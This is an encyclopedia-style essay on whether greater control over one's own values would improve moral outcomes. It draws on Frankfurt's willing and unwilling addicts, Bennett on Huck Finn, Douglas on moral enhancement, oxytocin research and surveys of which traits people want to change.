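# Whether control over one's own values would improve moral outcomes

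## What it means to control one's own values

Control over one's own values is the power to determine by choice which values one has. People have a little of this power. They can't start caring about opera or stop caring about money just by deciding to, but they can move to another city, practise a habit for years, see a therapist or take a drug, and end up caring about somewhat different things. Philosophers have discussed the subject mostly as part of free will and autonomy, and bioethicists as part of human enhancement. The moral question is whether things would go better for everyone affected by people's choices if people had more of this control.

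### Values, preferences and desires about desires

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and that guides many of her choices. Honesty, family, fame and the welfare of animals can all be values. Psychologists use the word in much the same way. According to Steinert's *Psychology and Value* (2023), most of them are interested in "values" in the plural, meaning broad motivational goals and guiding principles, and reserve the singular "value" for a quality of an object.

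A preference is a ranking of one option above another; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective, comparative evaluation. It may rest on values, but also on beliefs or habit. Someone may prefer the train to the plane because she cares about the climate, believes the train is cheaper, or has always taken the train. If her preference rests on a mistake about the fares, checking them will change it without changing her values. Some apparent changes of values are therefore only corrections of beliefs.

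People also have desires about their own desires. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, called these second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. One of his examples is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to desire the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he may even arrange things so that he can't. More often, a person wants a certain desire to be the one she acts on, which Frankfurt called a second-order volition. He called a creature with no such volitions a "wanton", and counted animals and very young children as wantons. An intelligent adult can be a wanton too, if he reasons carefully about how to get what he wants but never cares which of his desires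 he acts on.

Frankfurt then compared three addicts who have the same physiological condition and cannot resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. The wanton addict takes the drug without caring whether he is someone who wants it. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. In Frankfurt's view, the willing addict takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on. Yet his will is not free, because he would take the drug even if he disapproved of wanting it.

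The willing addict approves of his desire but does not control it. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, holds that the willing and the unwilling addict both lack control over what they do, but differ in whether their actions express their selves. Someone who is content with her values may likewise lack control over them without knowing it, so contentment is poor evidence of control. According to Frankfurt, a person whose will happens to match what she wants it to be, and who knows that she did not bring about the match, can still feel that she lacks something.

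Control over one's values is broader than control over a single desire, such as an addict's craving. An addict who has himself locked in a room changes his conduct but keeps the craving, while control over the craving itself would let him get rid of it. Control over values would let a man who lives for status come to care more about his friends, which would change hundreds of his choices.

Control over one's own values also has no moral direction of its own. Frankfurt wrote in a footnote that people need not judge their desires from a moral point of view and may form second-order volitions capriciously or irresponsibly. He mentioned people who act from kindness when they want to be kind and from nastiness when they want to be nasty. They have the will they want in both cases. So whether more control would improve anything depends on how people would use it.

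### What control over values is not

Freedom of action is the freedom to do what one wants, and people often mean this when they talk of living by their own values. A prisoner who loves his family and can't go home lacks this freedom, but he may still have considerable power over what he loves. The reverse is probably more common. A rich man in a free country can do nearly anything he likes, but he may be unable to stop caring what his neighbours think of him. Laws that protect free speech or free movement widen the range of values people can act on, but they help people reconsider those values only indirectly, if at all.

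Autonomy is closer to control over one's own values, and harder to separate from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and do not come from manipulative or distorting forces. Theories of autonomy usually require competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which on many accounts means being able to reflect on one's desires and endorse them. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but writers on autonomy adopted his account as a model, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

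A person can meet these conditions with very little control over her values. A woman raised in a religion, for example, may think hard about it as an adult and endorse it. Many theorists would count her as autonomous even if she could not make herself stop caring about it. Most adults can't rewrite their values, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that any plausible notion of basic autonomy must apply to most adults.

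A person can also have control over her values without much autonomy. Critics of Frankfurt's approach point out that manipulation or oppression may distort her second-order judgements as much as her ordinary desires. If her husband has persuaded her that a good wife has no ambitions, she may sincerely want to be rid of hers, and greater control over her values would let her remove them.

Philosophers also disagree about whether autonomy limits what a person can value. Reath (1998) describes two approaches in *Autonomy, ethical*. The first allows any values that the person accepts on her own. The second requires that she be able to revise her values when they fall short of some objective or reasonable standard, so morally flawed values can be a sign that she lacks autonomy. The second approach may be right about autonomy, but it would make a bad definition of control. If nobody with cruel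 values could count as in control of them, it would be true by definition that control improves people.

Control over one's values also differs from having someone else improve them. Moral enhancement is an intervention meant to give someone morally better motives or conduct, and a parent, a court or a government could carry it out on a person who never asked for it. She might become kinder without having exercised any control over her values. Suber (2002) argues that consent makes the difference in *Saving Machines From Themselves*, an essay on machines that could rewrite their own programs, which draws many of its comparisons from human life. He writes that it would be a horrible imposition if one person could make another vile, and content to be vile. If someone has agreed to each step, he thinks much of the basis for condemning the result is gone. On this view, a person can have help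 from others and still control her own values. A patient who asks a therapist to make him less jealous is using the therapist to carry out his own choice.

### Degrees of control

The weakest form of control is to choose one's company and surroundings and let them shape one's values. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* gives emigration and parenthood as examples. Research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that emigrants' values move closer to those of the society they have joined. Many new parents say their values changed, and some who had been fairly indifferent to raising a child came to value the child above almost everything else. The changes can be large, but the person has little control over the details. Someone who moves abroad to become more relaxed about work can't choose to be influenced only by the local attitude to work and not by the local attitude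 to women.

Habituation gives people more control over which trait they develop, because they choose the trait and then practise it. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones, and he treated pleasure in such acts as a sign that the character had formed. The method is slow, and Suber notes that education and habituation can entrench ways of thinking and feeling so deeply that more of the same can't undo them.

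Therapy and training add a method, and usually another person who knows it, but they still take effort. Suber gives the example of Alcoholics Anonymous, a programme with a known routine and some record of success. He writes that knowing what to do is easy compared with finding the heart to do it day after day until it takes root.

Drugs can spare people some of that effort, though so far they are imprecise. Caffeine makes a person more alert for a few hours but doesn't change her values. Stronger drugs and brain surgery can change more, but Suber judged in 2002 that using them for deep changes carried a high risk of death or disability, because the tools were crude and nobody knew well enough where to apply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, last revised 2019) lists mood-lifting drugs among the standard examples of enhancement, and genetic and neurological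 changes that would make people more peaceable, generous and just among the *potential* ones. It also contrasts such biomedical methods, which aim at particular traits, with prayer and psychoanalysis, which aim at the whole person.

The strongest form of control would be the power to edit one's values directly, choosing a value and having it the same day, which no one can do. Philosophers tend to picture this power as a pill. Heathwood discusses Dale Dorsey's case of Faith, who wants to be an astronaut but could take a pill that would make her prefer to be a highly regarded Air Force pilot. Suber thinks we will very likely have precise tools for changing the brain long before we know precisely how to use them, because manipulating the parts of a brain is easier than understanding it.

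People today can therefore use every step on this scale except the last. The scale measures how precisely a person can choose the values she ends up with, not how much she changes. Suber treats precision and depth as independent. The emigrant's values, for example, may change a great deal in ways she never chose.

Even perfect precision would not solve one of the addicts' problems. Suppose a drinker could remove his craving by pressing a button. If his desire to drink is stronger than his desire to lose the craving, he has no reason to press it. He might use the same power to remove his guilt instead. Suber concludes that self-modification favours the stronger desire, whether it is a desire for something, such as a drink, or a desire about one's own desires. So the power would help people who already want to reform more than they want what they would give up, and it could make the others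 worse.

### Compared with what

People who do not choose their values still acquire them from their upbringing, from advertising, from institutions such as armies and churches that set out to instil them, and from slow, unintended drift. Drift alone can change a person's values greatly. Suber observes that plenty of sensible, decent people, if they think back ten or twenty years, will admit that their younger selves would have deplored what they are now, and are happy about it.

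The case for more control depends on how people's own choices compare with these influences. Evidence that people choose their values well or badly can't settle it alone, because parents might choose better for them and advertisers might choose worse. Parents and neighbours have a stake in a child's growing up considerate, since they will have to live with her, so they teach some lessons for their own and other people's benefit. An adult with more control might drop a few of those lessons. But advertisers gain when people care more about possessions, and dictators gain when people care more about obedience, so a person's own choice looks much better compared with their influence. Whether more control would improve moral outcomes therefore probably depends on which influence it would replace.

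The comparison is also between more control and less, since nobody could choose all her values without already having some to choose by. It concerns moral outcomes, so kindness that a woman learned from her grandmother counts as much as kindness that she chose, provided that she treats people equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some theorists of autonomy, by contrast, think a person's autonomy depends on the process by which she came to be as she is.

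### Motives, conduct and outcomes

"Morally better" can describe a person's motives (what she cares about and why she acts), her conduct (what she does), or moral outcomes. Moral outcomes are how well things go for everyone affected, including how people treat each other, whether or not she likes the result. Moral enhancement is usually about motives and conduct, but improving these can fail to improve outcomes. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a gain in altruism that compromised a person's survival skills would put the enhancement's overall value in question.

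Suppose a hospital manager makes herself more compassionate. If she is as overworked as before, her better motives may not change how she treats anyone. If she does act on her new compassion, she may be kinder to a surgeon who keeps making mistakes and let him stay in his job, which harms his patients.

The optimistic claim is that people with more control over their values would choose to be kinder, fairer and more productive, and that everyone would be better off as a result. One doubt is that people may fail to coordinate. A person's kindness may benefit others more than it benefits her, so each person might do best to keep her selfish values even though all would gain if everyone gave them up. Another is that people could be manipulated, meaning influenced in ways that bypass or exploit their judgement. Anyone who could steer a person's choice of values could win a loyalty that the victim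 would afterwards regard as her own. The last is that people may choose unreliably, either in a passing mood or by misjudging what a new value will lead them to do, and once they have it they may no longer want to go back.

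## The argument that people would choose better values than they have

The optimistic claim about control over values depends on four premises:

1. Much wrongdoing goes against the wrongdoer's own considered values. People do it from temper, prejudice or weakness of will.
2. People's wishes about which desires to have are morally better than the desires themselves.
3. People who gained control over their values would act on those wishes.
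4. Better motives lead to better outcomes.

A father who hits his children when he loses his temper, and is ashamed afterwards, fits all four. He already disapproves of what he does and wishes he were calmer. He would presumably accept a reliable cure for his temper, and his children would be better off. The argument assumes that a great many people are like him.

### Wrongdoing against one's own values

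John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), blamed bad conduct on weak consciences rather than strong desires. He thought strong impulses were dangerous only when the aims that ought to balance them stayed weak, and that people with strong feelings could also develop the strongest love of virtue and the sternest self-control. If he was right, a violent man could become better by keeping his energy and developing a conscience equally strong, and more control over his values might let him do that.

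Prejudice and temper can also keep people from living by values they already hold. The philosopher Thomas Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, calls such emotions "counter-moral". They are plainly bad motives, or they interfere with whatever the good motives are, whether sympathy, moral reasoning or a mixture. One of his examples is a strong aversion to certain racial groups, which may bias a person without her noticing while she tries to weigh two people's claims fairly. Another is the impulse to violent aggression, which can cloud someone's mind after only a mild provocation.

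But many people do harm because they think it is right. Fiske and Rai (2014), in *Why are people violent?*, argue that most violence, including revenge, corporal punishment, honour killing and genocide, has moral motives. In their view, the attacker feels as he acts that his victim ought to suffer or die, rather than making up an excuse afterwards. People use violence to protect, repair or end relationships, and their ideal of those relationships comes from their culture. In The Marshall Project's *Can Violence Be Virtuous?* (2015), an interview about this theory, the interviewer credits their book with showing that more than half of urban homicides come from "beefs" or vendettas.

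If Fiske and Rai are right, greater self-control could make some people more violent. In the forum discussion *How Could They?*, Rai compares violence with other hard things that people think they ought to do, such as telling the truth or jumping into icy water to save someone from drowning. Violence can distress the person who commits it, and he may need training and encouragement to go through with it. Suppose a young man believes he must kill an enemy to avenge his brother but dreads doing it. Only weakness of will stops him, and with more control over his values he might get rid of the dread. Rai concludes that teaching potential offenders self-control is the wrong approach, and that violence will fall only when people come to see it as immoral.

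This objection has limits. A man can feel fully justified when he throws a punch and condemn it the next morning, so a momentary moral motive isn't the same as a considered value. Fiske and Rai (2014), in *The prevailing wisdom*, a later chapter of the same book, accept that people typically have many motives at once, some for violence and some against it. Violence is also only one kind of wrongdoing, and a man who neglects his elderly mother probably doesn't think it his duty to do so. But honour killings and genocides take planning, and the people who plan them have time to reconsider. The premise is therefore more plausible for everyday wrongs and sudden violence than for organised violence, which can kill far more people.

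### Wishes about one's own desires

People are often calm and away from temptation when they think about what sort of person they want to be. That is some reason to expect their second-order desires to be better than the desires those are about. *Self-modification, morality, and drugs*, an essay from an online discussion forum, also argues from consistency. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. More generally, if someone has concluded that a thing matters morally, and also feels that it does, she won't choose to stop noticing it and would rather notice it more reliably.

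The essay compares moral feelings to an immune system. A woman with hay fever will gladly take a drug that stops her body from reacting to pollen, which is harmless, but she won't switch off her whole immune system, because it protects her from infections. In the same way, she might want to lose her guilt about something harmless but keep her horror of cruelty. If people edited their moral feelings like this, they would become more accurate.

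Commenters on the essay found weak points in the argument. One replied that it fails where refusing to change would have very bad consequences, and that people may leave a trait alone because they are afraid of breaking something else. Another described someone torn between revulsion at a cow's slaughter and a craving for steak. Whichever way she decides about eating meat, she has a reason to delete the feeling that opposes her decision, though she may later change her mind. The argument gives her a reason to protect her sensitivity to whatever she *believes* is morally significant, so it helps only if she is roughly right about that.

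In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974) discusses people with bad moralities, meaning moralities whose principles he deeply disapproves of. He uses "sympathy" to mean every kind of fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone's loneliness or reluctance to bring misfortune on him. Sympathy is a feeling and not a judgement about what one ought to do, so it can conflict with a person's morality.

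Huck Finn, the boy who narrates Mark Twain's novel, is helping an enslaved man, Jim, run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they come near the place where Jim will be free, Huck begins to feel guilty. The only principles he knows are those of rural Missouri, where slaves are property, so he thinks he is wronging a woman who never did him any harm. He decides to go ashore and report Jim, and immediately feels happy and light. But as he paddles off, Jim calls him the best friend he ever had, and Huck loses his resolve. When two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck says he is white. He thinks he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right. Bennett points out that Huck can find many reasons for giving Jim up but none for protecting him, only feelings.

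If Huck could have removed his sympathy for Jim, the result would have depended on when he tried. Before he set off in the canoe, he wanted to do what he thought was his duty and report Jim. If he had suspected that he would lose his nerve, he would have had good reason, given what he believed, to remove the sympathy in advance, and Jim would have gone back into slavery. Fifty yards from the raft, with Jim calling after him, Huck might not have been able to remove it, because the feeling that kept him from reporting Jim would probably also have kept him from making himself willing to do so.

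After Huck lies to the slave-hunters, his mood changes again. He reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest. In that mood he might have removed his conscience instead. Later in the book he remarks that he would poison a dog that had no more sense than a conscience. Jim would have been safe with a Huck who had no conscience, at least while Huck's affection lasted. Bennett thinks that Huck will mostly act well without principles, because his sympathies are broad and kind, but that people need principles for times when they are angry, mean or depressed.

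Heinrich Himmler commanded the SS and the Nazi concentration camps, and was responsible for the murder of millions of Jews and others. His sympathy made him suffer, but he might well have refused to remove it if he could, and been proud of refusing. He had nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician put down to a divided mind. In a speech to SS generals, he praised men who had stood before hundreds of corpses and remained "decent fellows". As Bennett reads the speech, Himmler thought that only the weak took the easy way out and stifled their sympathies, and he admired men who kept theirs and killed anyway. He didn't want his men to become heartless ruffians or to have nervous breakdowns.

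In Frankfurt's terms, Himmler wanted to feel sympathy but did not want to act on it. More control over his values would have let him keep enough sympathy to think well of himself and strengthen his resolve until the sympathy no longer troubled him. His victims would have gained nothing from the sympathy he kept. The same control could have done more harm if his subordinates had had it. A guard whose sympathy threatened to weaken his resolve was in much the same position as Huck, and if he could have removed that sympathy, he might have gone on killing.

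Bennett's third example, the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, comes closest to welcoming such a change. Edwards taught that sinners deserve eternal torment, and that the saints in heaven will watch it and rejoice. They will feel no pity for the damned, because they will know that God feels none. Bennett thinks this implies that people can adjust their pity to fit what an authority dictates.

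Bennett would rather have people test their principles against their sympathies. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always override principle. A mother may have to hand her terrified child to a doctor, and he thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War despite many ghastly incidents. But nobody can coherently say that her own current morality is bad, so she has to keep it open to correction in other ways, such as by consulting her sympathies. If she deletes a feeling because it conflicts with her principles, she may delete her best evidence that the principles are wrong.

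Philosophers have argued since then about whether Huck deserves praise. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) argues that he does, against James Montmarquet, who it says denied this because Huck doesn't believe he ought to help Jim. For moral outcomes, whether Jim goes free matters more. An early reply, *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), attributes to Bennett the view that when sympathy defeats morality, irrationality also defeats reason. An optimist could deny this and say that Huck hadn't reasoned far enough, since more thought would have shown him that nobody can own Jim. That may be true, but people would get power over their values without first becoming more thoughtful, and many reflect no more than Huck does.

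### Whether people would act on their wishes

Even people with admirable second-order desires might not act on them. In *A System of Logic*, Mill argued against the fatalist, who believes he can't alter the character that his upbringing and circumstances gave him. Mill agreed that circumstances form a person's character, but he counted the person's own desire to mould it as one of the most influential of those circumstances. A person can't change his character just by willing it, but the people who brought him up couldn't either. They had to choose suitable means, and he can do the same if his habits are not too fixed.

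Followers of the social reformer Robert Owen objected that people don't choose whether they want to change. Mill agreed, and thought the wish generally came from experience, either of the painful consequences of one's present character or of a strong feeling of admiration or aspiration aroused by chance. Neither is a dependable source of moral improvement. A drinker has a reason to change because he suffers from his drinking, but a landlord who bullies his tenants may suffer nothing, because the painful consequences fall on them. And a young man may admire a ruthless businessman instead of a generous one.

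However, some bad traits should be easier to give up. Mill observed that people continue harmful habits after they have stopped enjoying them, because they have grown used to willing the same acts. Someone in this position would lose little by changing.

Douglas argues that people may use biomedical means to change themselves. He counts a change as a moral enhancement if it can reasonably be expected to improve a person's motives taken together. He imagines a man called Smith, who will have at least some bad motives unless he takes a pill that weakens certain emotions. The pill has no side effects, nobody forces Smith to take it, and he would take it for the best possible reasons. Douglas thinks such treatments could plausibly exist within about a century, because aggression and racial aversion are fairly simple emotional drives and scientists have begun to understand their biology. Twin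 and adoption studies point to a genetic contribution to aggression, and brain imaging suggests that the amygdala is important in racial aversion.

Douglas considers several reasons Smith might still hesitate. Michael Sandel has argued that people who enhance themselves show too strong a desire to change and too little acceptance of "the given". Douglas replies that Smith should not accept his own bad motives. Smith might worry that a pill is unnatural, but medicine uses technology too. He might fear losing his identity, but he would still be the same person, and Douglas thinks he has reason to keep his most basic traits only if they have some value. He might also fear losing the freedom to act badly. Douglas answers that if the pill suppresses emotions that get in the way of Smith's better self, it probably makes him freer to act well.

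Douglas also thinks that a person's earlier motives do not determine how good his later ones are. He describes a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally, is sickened by the other protesters, and comes away with much less aversion to Jews. The man's motives have improved even though he went out of racism. This supports the optimist's case, because it means people could become better even if they changed themselves out of vanity or to please their wives.

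Forsberg and Douglas note in *Moral enhancement* that several authors have defended voluntarily pursuing moral enhancement by biomedical means. Verkiel reports that John Harris disagreed with Douglas's proposal, and adds that moral enhancement is harder to define than cognitive enhancement.

Whether Smith *may* take the pill is a different question from whether people like him *would*, and Douglas assumes that anyone who takes it does so for the best reasons. Douglas also mentions that Smith may enjoy his bad emotions. A man who enjoys despising his neighbours may agree that he ought to be fairer and still never get round to taking the pill. As Suber argued, self-modification favours whichever desire is stronger, so whether people would choose better values depends on how strongly they want to be morally better. Surveys of what people want to change in themselves are one source of evidence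 about that.

### From better motives to better outcomes

Some improvements in one person are bad for others. A job applicant who makes herself more intelligent, for example, may take a job that someone else would have got. Douglas argues that moral improvement is different, because on any plausible moral theory a person's better motives will tend to benefit other people. He allows for exceptions, since a helpful act may do unforeseen harm, a concern for justice may lead someone to punish a wrongdoer, and a better set of motives may include a few worse ones.

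Some consequentialists hold that a motive is good only because it has good consequences, and on their theory the premise is true by definition. People would still have to find out which motives have good consequences before they could choose them, and Douglas points out that these motives vary from person to person. More sympathy would improve someone who feels little of it, but probably not someone whom it already overwhelms. Even an aggressive impulse may be the right one when a stranger is attacking somebody in the street.

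Mill thought that people who develop their own characters can become more valuable to others as well as to themselves. But he also thought that having to obey strict rules of justice for the sake of others develops a person's concern for them. On his view, some motives that benefit others come from restraint, and a person might never have chosen them for herself.

People who want to be better may well decide to become more empathetic. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy is a poor moral guide, because people feel it more readily for those who are close or similar to them. Huck's sympathy has this limit, since he can't bring himself to betray his friend but never considers that slavery is wrong. A woman who doubled her empathy might likewise become more devoted to her own family or nation and less fair to everyone else.

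Experiments with the hormone oxytocin seemed to show this happening. In *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism*, De Dreu, Greer and colleagues (2011) suspected that oxytocin influenced people's tendency to see their own group as superior, which they thought also helped group members to trust and cooperate with each other. One experiment measured how far participants attributed uniquely human emotions to their own group and to another. Two more gave participants the option of sacrificing one person to save a larger number. In the version with a runaway trolley, described in Scientific American's *The Prejudice Hormone*, Dutch men who had taken oxytocin were less likely to sacrifice a Dutchman than a German or an Arab. Across the experiments, oxytocin mainly increased favouritism towards the participants' own group, and to a lesser extent made them think worse of outsiders.

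De Dreu also co-led a study in which oxytocin made people more dishonest when their lies served their group. He told Yong, in *Oxytocin Boosts Dishonesty*, that the hormone shifts people's focus from themselves to their group, without making them more moral or more immoral. If so, someone who took oxytocin to become less selfish might succeed without treating outsiders any better.

Other results suggest that oxytocin does not always increase favouritism. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* mentions one study in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders' pain, and another in which it increased cooperation with both insiders and outsiders when the groups were not competing. *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking* reports in its title that favouritism disappeared, though participants also took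 another person's perspective.

Researchers have also failed to replicate some of the most famous findings on oxytocin. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022), in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, trace the history of a 2005 paper that reported that a nasal dose increases trust and became the most cited paper on the hormone. A 2015 review counted six failed replications. The paper's senior author then took part in a large preregistered study, and in 2020 the researchers gave up the general claim that oxytocin increases trust. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, tried twice to reproduce another large effect on trust, measured by how open participants left an envelope of confidential information. Both attempts failed, though a small effect remained possible.

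These failures concern trust, and Leng and colleagues found similar problems with studies of how well people read emotions in faces. They do not directly refute the findings on ethnocentrism, but those findings come from the same kind of experiment, so they are weak evidence that oxytocin makes people partial. For the same reason, the optimist can't count on a nasal spray to make people kinder. The worry about empathy doesn't depend on oxytocin. It applies mainly to people who would increase their empathy, and much less to people who would weaken a racial aversion, as Douglas proposes.

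One person's better motives may also lead other people to behave worse. Douglas imagines two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who have agreed to limit their catches. Neither can see what the other catches, but each can see the other's motives, and Jim always does whatever benefits him most. If Jack is sure to overfish, Jim gets 5 by keeping to the agreement and 1 by overfishing, so he keeps to it. If Jack changes and always keeps his word, Jim gets 10 by keeping to the agreement and 11 by overfishing, so he overfishes. One of the two men overfishes in either case, but after Jack's reform it is Jim instead of Jack.

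With slightly different payoffs, Douglas gets the opposite result. Sam is also self-interested. When his partner Sally overfishes, he gets 5 by overfishing and 1 by keeping to the agreement, so he overfishes too. When she keeps to the agreement, he gets 10 by doing the same and 9 by overfishing, so her good motives make him behave better. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, one player's good motives don't change how a self-interested partner behaves, because the partner free-rides whatever the other player does. Douglas concludes that moral enhancement is unlikely to increase free-riding overall, but his examples don't show how common each kind of situation is.

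### What would count as evidence

The premise about wrongdoing is empirical. Researchers could ask people in a calm moment how they would judge a certain act, and later compare their answers with what they do. Regret afterwards would be weaker evidence, because someone in prison may only regret being caught. If Fiske and Rai are right, many violent people will have approved of the violence beforehand as well as during it.

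What people wish to value is also an empirical question, but whether those wishes are better than their present desires is partly a moral one. Looking at changes that every plausible moral theory would count as improvements, as Douglas does with racial aversion, can reduce the disagreement. The most useful evidence would come from people whose neighbours approve of some cruelty. Huck would be an exception if most of them secretly wished to feel more sympathy for its victims, but if most wished to feel less, more control over their values could do serious harm.

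To test whether people would act on their wishes, researchers could offer them a safe and effective way to change, then see which traits they chose and whether they kept the change. Asking people what they want wouldn't be enough, because someone who wishes to be kinder may still prefer to lose their shyness if they can change only one thing. Researchers could also test whether better motives improve outcomes, once they had defined which motives are better. They would have to measure how other people fare, including strangers and members of other groups, as well as how compassionate the changed person feels.

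The premises also have to be true of the same people. Those who most want to be better may already be considerate and use control over their values only to correct small faults, while those who do the most harm may see no faults in themselves. Studies could then find a lot of moral self-improvement but very little change in how much people hurt each other.

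## What people say they would change in themselves, and whether they manage it

Nobody can yet offer people an easy and reliable way to choose their values. Psychologists have instead asked people which traits they would like to change, and followed some of them for a few months to see whether they changed. Reynolds (2020), writing for the British Psychological Society, mentions a 2016 study in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, emotional stability, conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness to experience.

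A trait is a lasting pattern in how someone feels and behaves, so it isn't quite a value. Compassion and fairness are close to values, since a compassionate person cares about other people's suffering. Anxiety is not, and someone who wants to be less anxious may not want to care about anything new. Byerly, in *Is improving your personality a moral duty or a category confusion?*, thinks traits and values are less distinct than they seem. He cites evidence that people who care about fitting in or having fun are more likely to be extraverted, and that people who care about using time well are likely to be conscientious. In one study, differences in goals predicted 74% of the variation in everyday extraverted behaviour. Even so, surveys about traits are only indirect evidence of what people would do with control over their values.

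### Which traits people want to change

In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), the psychologists Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin had 800 people rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. Another 958 people who knew them well rated the same traits and said how much they wanted their friend or relative to change. People were less keen to change morally relevant traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than less morally relevant ones, such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The difference remained after Sun and Goodwin controlled for current trait levels, so it wasn't only because people already rated themselves higher on the moral traits.

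The informants wanted the same kinds of change, but less of it. If people neglected their moral traits out of selfishness alone, their friends would probably disagree with them, because a friend gets much of the benefit when someone becomes kinder. Perhaps the informants were thinking of what would be good for the person they were rating. Or perhaps people mostly keep company with those who treat them well, in which case even someone who is cruel to his employees could get a good report from his friends.

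Sun and Goodwin also compared people's wishes with their present levels of each trait. People generally wanted to improve most on their weakest traits, but this connection was looser for moral traits. In *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, an interview published by Washington University in St. Louis, Sun explains that very introverted people usually want to become more comfortable in company, while people who say they aren't especially honest, humble or compassionate tend not to feel much need to change. This may matter more for moral outcomes than the average wish to improve, because the world would gain more if one very dishonest person became honest than if many honest people became slightly more honest, and very dishonest people don't seem especially keen to change.

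Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, studied the same question in older and larger samples. One sample was 2,792 German-speaking adults who had signed up for an online programme to increase their well-being, and the other was 6,787 English-speaking visitors to a website that offers free character tests. Participants rated how much they wanted to change on each of 24 "character strengths", from "much less than I currently am" to "much more". These strengths are traits that most people regard as good, such as creativity, humour, fairness and forgiveness.

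On average, people wanted more of all 24 strengths, and only a few people wanted less of any. They were keenest on creativity, bravery, perseverance, zest, love, self-regulation, gratitude and hope. They were less keen than average on honesty, kindness, fairness, teamwork, forgiveness and humility, and on a few strengths that have less to do with other people, such as prudence.

Gander and Wagner randomly assigned 1,018 of the German speakers to eight weeks of training, in which each could choose one strength to work on. If they had chosen evenly, about 4% would have picked each strength. Instead, 16% chose self-regulation, 14% zest and 12% hope, while 3% chose honesty, 1% kindness, and less than 1% each fairness and teamwork. These figures probably understate people's interest in improving their moral traits. Participants could choose only from the five strengths they had said they most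 wanted to increase, which left out more moderate wishes, such as to be kinder. They had also volunteered for a programme that promised to make them happier, which was unlikely to attract people mainly because they wanted to become fairer.

Gander and Wagner also found an exception to the rule that people want what they lack. Those who were already spiritual wanted to become more so, while those who weren't rarely wanted to start. They mention earlier research in which people higher in Machiavellianism, the readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, also had a stronger wish for more of it. A person who wants to be less shy dislikes being shy, but a devout or scheming person may well approve of being that way. If values are more like spirituality than shyness, people with more control over their values might strengthen the ones they already have, and become more different from each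 other without becoming better on average.

### Why moral traits come low on the list

In *What's In It for Me?* (2025), Sun and the marketing scholar Jonathan Berman tested several explanations in four preregistered studies in the United Kingdom, with 252, 110, 303 and 301 participants. According to a London Business School article with the same title, based on a conversation with Berman, participants imagined changing one aspect of themselves enough to make a noticeable difference in their daily lives, and judged how this would affect other things, such as their happiness.

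Sun and Berman's results supported two explanations for why people are less interested in improving their moral traits than their other traits. Participants saw fewer deficiencies in their moral traits, and they expected other improvements to do more for their well-being. After controlling for perceived deficiencies, Sun and Berman found that people most wanted to improve the traits that they thought would help them achieve their goals, such as intelligence and efficiency, or make them happier from day to day, such as lower anxiety. They were less interested in traits that they expected to bring more meaning, closer relationships or higher status. The results ruled out three other explanations: that people think moral traits are harder to change, that they refuse to change traits at the core of who they are, and that they start with core traits because improving those would improve the rest,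 as when someone who becomes less anxious also becomes more sociable.

Participants expected moral improvements to raise their well-being, but by less than other changes would. Sun and Berman's first study defined morality partly in terms of self-sacrifice, which they worried could have put people off. They removed self-sacrifice from the definition in the next study, and participants still expected more happiness and success from other changes. An earlier version of the same work, *People Prioritize Well-Being Over Morality in the Context of Self-Improvement*, adds that people's expectations about an outcome better predicted which changes they wanted when they said they valued that outcome. People therefore seem to choose new traits according to what they already want. For example, someone who values achievement more than contentment would rather become efficient than calm.

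Gander and Wagner's results fit this explanation. When the link with morality was considered alone, people wanted the more moral strengths less. In the two samples, a strength that was one standard deviation more closely linked with moral character drew 0.14 and 0.09 standard deviations less desire to change. For a closer link with well-being, the desire to change was 0.23 and 0.11 standard deviations greater. When Gander and Wagner put these and other characteristics of the strengths into one analysis, the link with well-being still predicted people's wishes in both samples, but the link with morality did not. People wanted the more moral strengths less because those strengths tended to have weaker links with well-being, not because they were moral.

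Perceived deficiency is harder to interpret. Sun and Goodwin controlled for how people rated themselves, and people still had less desire to change their moral traits. Berman's account could reconcile these findings. He thinks people regard it as very bad to fall below a certain level of morality, but don't feel obliged to rise above it. On this view, two people could each rate themselves four out of five, one for honesty and the other for productivity, and only the second would see a shortfall. He adds that people compare themselves with the worst examples of bad behaviour, and that admitting they aren't moral enough would mean rethinking their lives, while admitting they are disorganised would not.

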